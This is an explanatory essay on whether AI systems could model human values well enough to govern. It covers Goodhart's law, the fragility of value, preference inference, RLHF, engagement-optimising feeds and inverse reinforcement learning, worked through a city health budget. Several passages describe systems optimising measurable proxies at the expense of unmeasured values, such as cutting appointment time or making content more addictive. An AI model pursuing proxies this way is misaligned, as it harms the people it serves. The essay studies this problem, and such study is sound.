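# Can AI systems model human values well enough to govern, or will they optimise easily measured proxies?

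## The question and the ideas it rests on

Governments have long used software to keep records and calculate payments, and some now use it to help decide who gets what. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could take on much more of this work depends partly on whether they could model what people value or would instead pursue whatever is easy to measure. This question belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but several of the ideas behind it come from monetary economics, moral philosophy and the evaluation of social programmes.

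A system that governs has to work from some record of what people care about, infer their values from it, combine the values of people who disagree, and act on the result. Each step can lose something that later steps can't restore. For example, if a value never gets into the record, no method of combining people's values will recover it.

Suppose a city lets an AI system divide its health budget among hospital wards, neighbourhood clinics, home nursing and ambulances. The city has good figures on waiting times and on how many patients are back in hospital within a month of going home (readmissions). It has no figures on whether staff treat patients with dignity, whether people trust the clinic, or how much time staff spend listening. At one clinic, a nurse sees patients for six hours a day. If she cuts appointments from ten minutes to seven, she can see 51 patients a day instead of 36, and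 the waiting-time figure improves. But patients may well have used the lost three minutes to bring up what was actually wrong, and the city doesn't measure whether they get the chance to do so.

### Prediction, action and entitlement

People who ask whether an AI system "understands human values" may be asking any of three things.

People who ask whether an AI system can model human values may be asking about prediction. For example, they may want to know whether the system can tell that a particular patient would rather wait an extra week for the doctor who knows her than see a new doctor tomorrow. Researchers can test this by comparing the system's predictions with what people say or do.

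Or they may be asking whether the system will act on what it knows. A system could predict this patient's wish perfectly and still send her to the stranger, because its designers built it to cut waiting times, a measure that doesn't include her wish. Kaj Sotala, in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, gives a human example of this gap. Someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum told him that, until a rather late age, they had thought people cried as a tactic to win sympathy. This person had nonetheless been socially successful, even charismatic. One self-reported anecdote is weak evidence, but it does show that a person can handle others skilfully while misunderstanding their motives and not sharing them. Researchers disagree about how far an AI system that learns human values will also act on them.

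Even if a system predicts every resident's values correctly and acts on them faithfully, it doesn't follow that it is entitled to govern the residents. A woman may know exactly how her husband will vote, but this gives her no right to cast his ballot. Accuracy counts for a great deal if political authority comes from good results, and for very little if it comes from consent or from each person having an equal say. People also have values about how others govern them. A resident may want officials to ask her, and may want the power to remove them, even when the officials would choose what she would have chosen. An accurate model of her values would include this, and a system that acted on the model would have reason to hand some decisions back to residents.

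Evidence about how well an AI system predicts people's values is much easier to collect than evidence about how it would act or whether it should have power, so people are always tempted to rely on it alone. If a system forecasts survey answers well, we still don't know how it would spend a budget or whether anyone should give it one.

### Values and what stands in for them

A person's *values*, as the term is used here, are what she thinks is important and would still endorse after reflection. A city has no direct record of these, only records of people's choices and, if it pays for surveys, their answers.

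A *revealed preference* is a ranking of options inferred from a person's choices, and a *stated preference* is the ranking she reports when asked. A man who smokes may buy cigarettes every day but say in a survey that he would rather quit. A health system that goes by his purchases will leave him alone, while one that goes by the survey will offer him a place in a clinic. It isn't obvious which has his values right. He may have given the answer he thought a nurse would like to hear, or he may have meant it and be addicted. To find out, someone would have to learn what he would endorse if he knew the facts and had time to think, which neither his purchases nor his survey answer can show. Both are still evidence, and often good evidence. But Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, take it as already established that nobody can infer preferences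 from behaviour alone, and values are further removed from behaviour than preferences are.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they care about. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), lists some familiar ones: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, citation counts for good research. He also gives the case for using them, which is that people have to make decisions even when the full set of things they value is too complicated to measure. Proxies can fall short in different ways, and Neth separates three:

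- A proxy may track some of the features that matter and ignore the others, as a budget does that looks only at waits and readmissions.
- It may cover everything that matters but weigh it too crudely, say by counting a day's wait and an act of disrespect as equal.
- It may track something that nobody values in itself but that tends to go along with what they do value. If the city counted written complaints as a sign of indignity, it would have a proxy of this kind.

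Sometimes a proxy has no single goal to stand in for. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) points out that the people choosing a measure may have conflicting goals, or may never have worked out what they want. His example is education, where the aims include satisfaction with life, fitness for the job market, curiosity and informed citizenship, which are all long-term and often conflict. Similarly, a better measure of "good care" in a city's health service won't help a council whose members mean different things by it.

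An *objective* is the quantity that designers build or train a system to increase. A number can be a proxy for years without being anyone's objective. For example, a manager can learn something about how clinics are doing from a chart of their waiting times. Once the budget system starts moving money to reduce those waiting times, they become an objective, and the manager may no longer be able to learn the same thing from the chart.

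### The complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued for many years that we can't make up for anything proxies leave out by writing down everything that matters. In *Complexity of value*, he argues that an AI that had to act acceptably without consulting people any further would need a large amount of information about what is good, and that no simple goal could replace that information. He breaks this claim into three parts.

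The first part is that value has many independent components. Yudkowsky borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness in who gets what, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. To test whether one item reduces to another, for example whether freedom matters only because free people are happier, Yudkowsky imagines a system that cares only about happiness. While it has little power, it might well give people some more freedom, since that helps a bit. With great power it would find far more efficient ways to produce happiness, such as setting brains permanently to bliss, and would no longer have a reason to give people freedom. The same reasoning applies to the health budget. A manager might defend listening to patients because it reduces readmissions, and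 up to a point it may. But a system looking for the cheapest way to reduce readmissions will probably find something cheaper than listening, such as a stricter rule about whom the ward lets back in.

The next claim, that no short formula generates all these components, has weaker support. Yudkowsky argues that there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings of data, so most long strings have no short description, and we should expect the same of value. But human values weren't drawn at random from all long strings. Evolution and culture shaped them, and both might leave a good deal of pattern. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no central demonstration that every simple proposal must fail, and that the matter can't be finally settled without answering some questions about the nature of ethics. His case rests on a presumption against simple formulas and a record of failed ones, starting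 with Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure.

The last idea is that value is fragile. If a complete description of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, Yudkowsky writes, a system working from 950 of them might produce none of the value rather than 95% of it. His earlier essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has every human value except the dislike of repetition, and so might replay one perfect experience for ever. Another mind might enjoy the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. He holds that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal on its own, but he doesn't claim this of every value.

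These examples assume a system that controls the whole future and faces no resistance. A city health service that ignores dignity provides worse care, but its patients can complain, move away or vote. So the claim that human values have many components applies to government fairly directly, but the claim that they are fragile applies only in a weaker form. How much weaker depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score well on its objective. In their formal work, Cross and colleagues likewise define a catastrophic set of goals by what happens as a system's optimising power grows without limit.

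Sotala still thinks that human values are complex, but he finds this less striking than he once did, because learning algorithms turned out to pick up complicated human concepts as a by-product of quite simple tasks. If a system can learn the details, nobody needs to write them down. Yudkowsky himself treats learning as the natural alternative to hand-written values, but he worries that the examples may lack the distinctions that matter. For example, if the clinics with short waits have always been the kind ones too, a system that learns from their records can't tell whether the short waits or the kindness made them good.

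### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s several central banks began to target the money supply. Each chose a measure of the total money in its economy that had moved steadily with national income, and so with inflation, and tried to control that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account, apparently by Charles Goodhart, on a central-banking blog, the breakdown was often worst for the measure that a country had picked as its target.

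*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". He made the observation in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law". If the blog account attributed to him is his, he meant it as a throwaway joke based on limited observation.

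*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the mechanism using wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. But a government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation depended on how people behaved when nobody was interfering with ring sales.

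Goodhart's law is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities, is broader than Goodhart's, which concerned statistical relationships. It also omits his qualifier "tend to", which is worth keeping because many targets do some good before they do harm. Theorists have since tried to work out the conditions under which a proxy fails.

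The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have made this point earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, over a year before the Sydney conference. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Where superiors judged a force by that share, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. A researcher who studied the police believed that some of these confessions were false, which would have inflated the share as well as distorting the sentences.

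Manheim reads Campbell as concerned with people who exploit a measure, and Goodhart with inferences that stop holding when the rules change. Campbell's problem could arise in the city if clinic managers started the clock late so that waits looked shorter than they were. Goodhart's could arise even if everyone were honest. Short waits may have been a fair sign that a clinic had enough nurses before the AI system arrived, but afterwards they may be a sign that appointments last only seven minutes.

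### Four levels of delegation

How much this matters depends on what a government hands over to AI systems. There are four levels of delegation, each leaving less to officials than the one before.

| Level | Public-sector example | In the city health budget |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | A tool gives a judge a risk score before a bail hearing | The system drafts a budget and the council votes on it |
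| Deciding cases under set rules | Software works out a benefit payment from a claimant's income and issues it | The system approves or refuses home nursing under criteria that the council wrote |
| Choosing means to set ends | A traffic-control system sets its own signal timings to cut delays | The system moves money between clinics to reduce waits and readmissions |
| Choosing the ends | A system sets a country's spending priorities in place of its parliament | The system decides how much waiting times matter against dignity |

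An adviser with a narrow objective does limited damage as long as someone who has sat in the waiting room reads its advice and can reject it. When a system decides cases, it takes account of unmeasured values only if the people who wrote the rules thought of them. A system that chooses how to meet a goal can search plans that no official has considered. This increases the optimisation pressure on the two measured figures, and listening time can disappear without anyone deciding to cut it. At the top level, officials no longer have a goal of their own to check the result against, and the question of whether the system is entitled to govern can no longer be put off.

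In practice the levels overlap. If the council approves every draft budget without reading it, its adviser is governing. Means and ends are even harder to separate. A council that asks for shorter waits and fewer readmissions has probably not said how many extra readmissions it would accept to cut the average wait by a day. The system has to trade one off against the other at some rate, and whoever sets that rate is choosing an end.

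## What choices and stated preferences record about people's values

A council that would rather not decide how many readmissions a shorter wait is worth could try to infer the answer from residents' choices. If patients often wait an extra week to see a doctor they know, the council could treat a familiar doctor as worth at least an extra week's wait. The system would then make trade-offs at the patients' own rate, and the council wouldn't have to defend a number it had chosen. Economists have worked with this idea since the 1930s, and much of the research on teaching human values to AI systems relies on it.

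### What consistent choices show

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumer demand that relied only on prices, incomes and purchases. Earlier economists had explained what people buy by the satisfaction they get from it, which nobody could measure. Samuelson assumed instead that people choose consistently. If a person buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she doesn't buy the second when she can afford the first. Revealed preference theory grew out of this condition.

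Suppose the city gives a resident £60 a month to spend on home help at £10 an hour and physiotherapy at £20 a session. She buys four hours of help and one session. Two hours and two sessions would also have cost £60, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. The next month, physiotherapy goes up to £25 and the city raises her allowance to £70. If she now spends all £70 on two hours and two sessions, she passes up her old basket, which would cost £65. Assuming she has some use for the spare £5, no fixed ranking of the baskets fits both choices. Her needs may have changed, or she may have chosen without much thought. If her allowance had stayed at £60, she couldn't have afforded either basket, and an observer would have learned nothing more about how she ranks them.

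If a person's choices contain no conflicts of this kind, and no cycles of three or more options, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, an observer can give each option a number such that she always chose the affordable option with the highest number. Economists call this number *utility*. So far, it only ranks her options. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used gambles to measure how strong preferences are. Suppose a patient's best outcome is seeing her own doctor today, which scores 1, and her worst is waiting a month, which scores 0. If she is indifferent between waiting a week for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of seeing the doctor today and a 30% chance of waiting a month, then waiting a week scores 0.7.

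Economists could do this without asking what people were thinking or judging whether their tastes were good. But people can choose consistently without valuing what they choose, like a smoker who buys cigarettes every day but would rather quit.

Real people are less consistent than the theory requires, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe how AI researchers usually allow for this. They assume that the probability of choosing an option *c* rises with its expected utility:

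$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If one clinic is better than another by one unit of utility, she picks it half the time when β is 0, about 73% of the time when β is 1, and about 95% of the time when β is 3. Researchers use this formula in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. They also use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they fit a model to people's comparisons of outputs and then train an AI system to score well according to that model.

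The formula treats mistakes as random, but many aren't. If patients tend to book whichever clinic the website lists first, the formula will treat a clinic's position on the list as a sign of its quality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to model mistakes as the result of limited time and attention, and to give more weight to choices people made after longer thought. Some assumption of this kind has to come from outside the data, because a person's goals provably can't be separated from her errors using behaviour alone.

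### Where choices and values come apart

Even an observer who understood people's mistakes perfectly could misread their deliberate choices. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but would have taken one if there had been two. Her choices alone suggest that her preference between an apple and nothing depends on how many apples are in the basket, though she would have liked an apple in both cases.

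A defender of revealed preference can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, so her choices don't conflict. This is right, but the observer then has to know about manners before he can list the options. And if he may redescribe the options whenever two choices conflict, no behaviour will count as inconsistent.

Sen also distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps a stranger out of sympathy feels better when the stranger does, while someone who helps out of commitment does it because she thinks it right, even if she expects to end up worse off. If a patient gives up an early appointment so that someone sicker can have it, her booking record will look like that of a person who doesn't mind waiting.

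Economists usually answer by adding other people's welfare, or a person's own principles, to her utility function. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) accept in *Full-Stack Alignment* that this is technically possible, but they think it poorly explains customs such as applause and bowing. Utility that includes her principles also no longer measures how well off she is. A city that used it to measure patients' welfare would make the most considerate ones wait longest.

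The philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it, and Frankfurt thought the second desire better reflects where he stands. One reply is that the addict can reveal this desire through his choices too, for example by paying for a place in a clinic or asking friends to keep his money. Another is that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about other desires. A man brought up to feel ashamed of dancing may want to lose his wish to dance, but he may be better off keeping it. If values are what people would endorse after reflection, an observer can't infer his values from either of his current desires, because reflection might lead him to drop the shame instead.

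What people want also depends on what they think they can get. The social theorist Jon Elster compared this to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people who have lived with deprivation so long that they ask for little. If a district has never had home nursing, few of its residents will request it, and if nurses are assigned by request, they will keep going elsewhere. A survey may not correct this, because stated preferences adapt too.

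Officials can misuse this argument to dismiss anything poor people say they want. Someone who asks for little may have given up on more, or may be making sensible use of what is available. The city could test which is true by providing home nursing in the district for a year and then asking residents whether they want to keep it. Their current conditions would still influence their answers, as they influenced their earlier silence, but residents would have lived both with and without the service.

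The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options may be "on a par", meaning that they aren't equal but neither is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Suppose she thinks neither is better. If they were exactly equal, an extra £100 on arrival should make moving the better option, which is hard to believe. A utility function can't represent options that are on a par, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

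Some philosophers reply that one option really is better and the person just doesn't know which, or that "better" is too vague a word to settle the case. Economists add that people do choose in the end. But someone who emigrates after a year of agonising leaves the same record as an emigrant who never cared about voting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and they recommend keeping separate scores for separate values, or using ranges instead of single numbers, so that hard choices stay visible. With a health budget built this way, the council could see that no agreed rate had been found for trading dignity against readmissions, and make the decision itself.

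### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a view "preferentist" if it holds that preferences represent human values well enough, that acting rationally means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that a well-designed AI system does this on people's behalf. They mainly object that a preference shows how a person ranks options but not why. One patient may choose a distant clinic because the staff are kind, and another because her sister works there. As long as nothing changes, a system can predict both patients' choices equally well. But if the kind staff move to a new clinic, the system needs to know the patients' reasons to predict which of them will follow.

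Some of the information is lost because many AI systems represent what a person wants as a reward for each step and add the rewards up. This makes it awkward to represent anything that matters over time, such as keeping a promise. For example, a patient may want the same nurse throughout her treatment, but a single visit doesn't show whether she has had one. Engineers can include her history in the description of every visit, but they have to know in advance that continuity matters to her.

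To keep the reasons behind a choice, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have proposed research that would model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, judging a clinic's kindness apart from its convenience, for example. She then weighs these assessments against each other where she can, leaving some pairs of options unranked, and finally she decides. The researchers doubt that observed decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the first two stages. They suggest that language models might supply some of the missing information, because they have learned how people use words like "kind" and "fair".

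They also doubt that preferences, even perfectly recorded, are the right target for most AI systems. They think a system should meet standards for its role that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. Most people already think this way about public servants. For example, a triage nurse isn't at fault for making a patient with a sprained wrist wait, even if he wants to go first.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and scored each against a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant.

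These figures probably overstate the pattern across the field. Smart and colleagues collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four well-known works. Those works include the founding papers of RLHF, a method based on preferences, so the sample was likely to contain many papers that treat values as preferences. Some of the scoring was also unreliable. Annotators agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but only 53% of the time on whether its description of values was "thin" (abstract and calculating) or "thick" (set in a social context). Still, four papers in five is a lot, and it is striking that so many researchers tried to align systems with values they didn't define.

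### Models that record people's reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* is a recent attempt to replace preferences with a richer account of what people value, and to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. Edelman and colleagues argue that information about values is lost at every level of an organisation. When a user wants meaningful connection, the recommendation system measures engagement, the company measures daily active users, and the market measures quarterly revenue.

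They consider two ways to improve this record of people's values and find both inadequate. Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices made under addiction, for example, or by asking what a person would want with full information. But somebody has to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and preferences can't settle that. AI developers have instead written values as plain-language instructions, such as "be helpful". But that instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it isn't clear whether helping means giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them.

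Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people build sentences but not what they say. One possible rule is that a value must be part of living well and not merely a means to something else. Another is that a person can replace a value only with one that corrects an error or omission in it.

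The best-developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and others. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people first wanted the chatbot to tell her not to do it because of the Bible. On reflection, they found they cared about things like whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation, and their answers form a map of which values people consider wiser.

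A city that used this method for its health budget would need a great deal of new data. Booking records cost almost nothing because patients produce them by booking, but for this method the city would have to interview residents at length and ask them to compare each other's values. It would also have to repeat much of the work for each kind of decision, because a value that is wise in a hospice may not be in an ambulance.

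It also isn't known whether the method records values correctly. Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but people can think a process fair when it has misunderstood them. An interviewer who asks people what lies behind their first answer may help them find what they care about, or may talk them into something milder. Edelman and colleagues say they don't yet know how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation, whether the method works for larger and more diverse populations, or whether an AI system that followed the resulting values would act in ways people endorse. Klingefjord also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment*, so independent tests would be very useful. That paper describes work on thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

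Smart and colleagues look instead to anthropology, quoting David Graeber's definition of value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in forms their society recognises. On this view, a researcher would have to study particular groups in particular circumstances, presumably by spending time with them, and couldn't expect one list of values to fit everybody. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that turning these ideas into a model a system could use is future work.

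### The case for preferences

Even if the critics are right about all of this, a government can still have good reasons to rely on preferences. One is that preferences are observable. Two officials who disagree about whether patients prefer the new clinic can count how many went there, but if they disagree about whether patients' deeper values favour it, each can interpret the same interviews to support his own view. A resident can also correct a record of her choices by choosing differently, without having to explain why.

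The other reason is that relying on preferences protects people from officials who think they know better. Edelman and colleagues give "acquiring wealth" as an example of what an interviewer might exclude, because it is only a means to an end. A woman who grew up in poverty may disagree, and it isn't obvious why the interviewer's view should prevail. A government that decides which of its citizens' wants are real values has a lot of power, even if its grammar for describing values allows for many different ones.

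Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences aren't neutral either. There are infinitely many pairs of options to ask about, so whoever picks the questions must already have some idea of what matters. This is convincing for surveys. It also applies, less obviously, to purchases and bookings, because people can only choose from what someone has decided to offer. A resident can't reveal a preference for longer appointments if every clinic gives her seven minutes.

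Both approaches rely on judgements by someone other than the resident, but they differ in how many they involve and how easily she can overrule them. A record of past bookings will probably do for choosing an appointment time, where people happily trade one consideration against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept learning from preferences when the task is narrow in this way. Past choices are a poor basis for deciding whether to close a hospice.

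### A user with two selves

The argument from paternalism assumes that a system which follows people's choices at least gives them what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this assumption can fail even when the system's operators have no selfish motives. In their example, a party host sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

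Their model concerns a person looking at a stream of posts or videos. She has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat what the reflective self wants as what she really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective self, as long as she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing with the time.
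- *q* is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Her visit has two phases. While her reflective self is interested, she looks at 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to hook her. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*, since she could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases together gives:

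$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the net benefit would be negative, her reflective self foresees this and she doesn't visit at all.

Take *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and suppose that the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without making it any better:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
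|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 (10/11) | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Every item after the tenth leaves her one unit worse off. A platform that measures only visit length records steady improvement until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this result does not depend on the particular numbers. When only moreishness changes, the content that keeps her longest always leaves her with no net benefit.

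Suppose the platform had improved its content instead, so that her reflective self stayed interested for longer. With *p* at 0 and *q* at 0.95, she also looks at 20 items, and her net benefit is 20. Visit length is the same in both cases, so the platform could not tell from any amount of such data whether her net benefit was 20 or zero.

The two changes usually happen together. Funny videos are harder to stop watching partly because they are better. If the average value of an item rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the user does best when *p* is about 0.68. She then looks at about 12 items and gains nearly 15, which is more than she gained from content with no pull. A platform that raises engagement this far therefore helps her, but if it keeps going, her benefit falls and reaches zero when she is looking at nearly 30 items.

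Kleinberg and colleagues show that, in this model, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They also find that engagement can mislead even when users have no impulsive self, if content takes longer to deliver less value. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Public services have many similar cases. A patient who visits a clinic five times may be happy with it, or the first four visits may have failed to solve her problem.

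A platform can't tell from the length of visits alone whether users are enjoying themselves or are only hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying a small number of users to see whether satisfaction rises or falls as visits get longer, and counting how many people come back. A platform could also insert a pause and see who leaves, since users who are enjoying themselves will carry on and those who were only hooked have a chance to go.

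Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective preferences should take priority, so their model doesn't show that they should. A person can be too reflective and regret an evening of silly videos that did her good. The model also leaves out habit, so a user's tastes stay the same however long she uses the platform.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this kind of gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would reply,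 retweet, linger and so on. Each participant rated the tweets from both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see others like each one. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance.

People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry accounts may have asked for an angry feed. By using recent tweets from the accounts each person followed as the baseline, Milli and colleagues could look for anything the algorithm added.

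The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 of the chronological feed's standard deviation, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side.

Users rated the algorithm's selection of tweets slightly higher than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its selection of political tweets lower, by 0.18. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The algorithm was therefore a success by revealed preference, but by stated preference it was about as good as no algorithm, and worse on politics. The differences in ratings are modest and don't support the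 popular idea that people hate what the algorithm shows them. They are, however, in the direction that Kleinberg and colleagues would lead one to expect if political anger is moreish.

Milli and colleagues then ranked tweets by stated preference, picking the ten that each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the algorithm's. However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, and the feed included fewer tweets of any kind from political opponents. People seem to dislike abuse when it targets them or their friends.

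This is hard to reconcile with the idea that impulsive clicking divides people politically and that asking them to reflect would reduce the division. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement showed people more from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. Perhaps people are embarrassed to favour their own race but comfortable favouring their own party. If so, reflection corrects only the biases that people disapprove of in themselves.

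These results call for caution. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they may have tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets. Nobody used the stated-preference feed. About half of the tweets available for it were ones that the engagement algorithm had already chosen, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to pick. The study also didn't follow people over time. Milli and colleagues point to a larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram, by Andrew Guess and others, which changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other party. That experiment couldn't measure what happens when writers learn which posts an algorithm promotes and write more like them.

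Milli and colleagues also tested a small change to the stated-preference feed. When a user had rated two tweets the same, they put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side. The researchers made the judgement that hostility is bad, but they didn't override anyone's ratings, because they applied it only to tweets that the user had rated equally. Ties were common because users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no" about some twenty tweets.

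## Inferring values from observed behaviour

Milli and colleagues asked each person about some twenty tweets. A city can't question every resident about every service, but it has years of records of what residents did: which clinic they booked, how long they waited and when they gave up. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring people's goals from records like these.

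In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a *reward function*, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and a system learns by trial and error to score well. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give scrambling an egg as an example of a task where the right reward function is unclear. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone who can already scramble eggs and looks for a reward function that explains what she does.

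To infer a person's values from her behaviour, an observer records what she chose and what else she could have chosen. The observer then assumes a model of how her goals lead to her choices, for example that she usually picks what is best for her but sometimes makes mistakes. A computer then searches for the goals that would make the recorded choices most probable if the model were true.

### What an 80/20 split shows

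Suppose a patient has booked a hundred appointments, 80 at the Mill Road clinic and 20 at the Station clinic, and both had free slots every time. The usual noisy-choice model is again the exponential formula with β for her reliability, now applied to rewards. Dividing one probability by the other gives:

$$\frac{P(\text{Mill Road})}{P(\text{Station})} = e^{\beta (R_{M} - R_{S})} = \frac{80}{20}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta (R_{M} - R_{S}) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

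Her bookings fix only the product of β and the difference in reward. Many pairs of numbers multiply to 1.39:

| Reliability (β) | Difference in reward | What she is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | Strongly prefers Mill Road but books carelessly |
| 1 | 1.39 | In between |
| 10 | 0.139 | Barely prefers Mill Road but books with great care |

A thousand more bookings would make the figure of 1.39 more precise, but they wouldn't help anyone split it into its two parts.

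As long as β is the same for all her choices, a mistake about its size multiplies all her inferred rewards by the same number and doesn't change their ranking. If she also splits 94 to 6 between two pharmacies, the observer can infer that the choice of pharmacy matters about twice as much to her as the choice of clinic. But the mistake does matter when the city compares people. A retired man who thinks hard about each booking and a father who books on his phone while cooking may both split 80 to 20 between the clinics. If the city has to close Mill Road, their bookings won't show which of them would lose more.

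Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. As Rawat and Rust explain, they usually assume that the person always picks what is best for her, and that her choices look random only because the observer can't see all her reasons. On this reading, the patient may have gone to the Station clinic on the 20 days when her sister could drive her there. A system that treated those bookings as mistakes and always sent her to Mill Road would then make her worse off.

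### Goals spread over several steps

Choices that lead to further choices are harder to interpret. Suppose a patient always phones for an appointment and then attends. Here are two accounts of what she gets out of it, in made-up units:

| Action | Phoning is a chore | Phoning is a pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Phones the clinic | −2 | 3 |
| Then attends | 10 | 5 |
| Then stays away | 0 | −5 |

Both accounts assign a total value of 8 to phoning and attending, −2 to phoning and staying away, and 0 to not phoning. They therefore predict the same behaviour, even if her choices are noisy. But if the city started booking appointments automatically, she would be 2 better off if phoning was a chore and 3 worse off if she enjoyed the chat with the receptionist.

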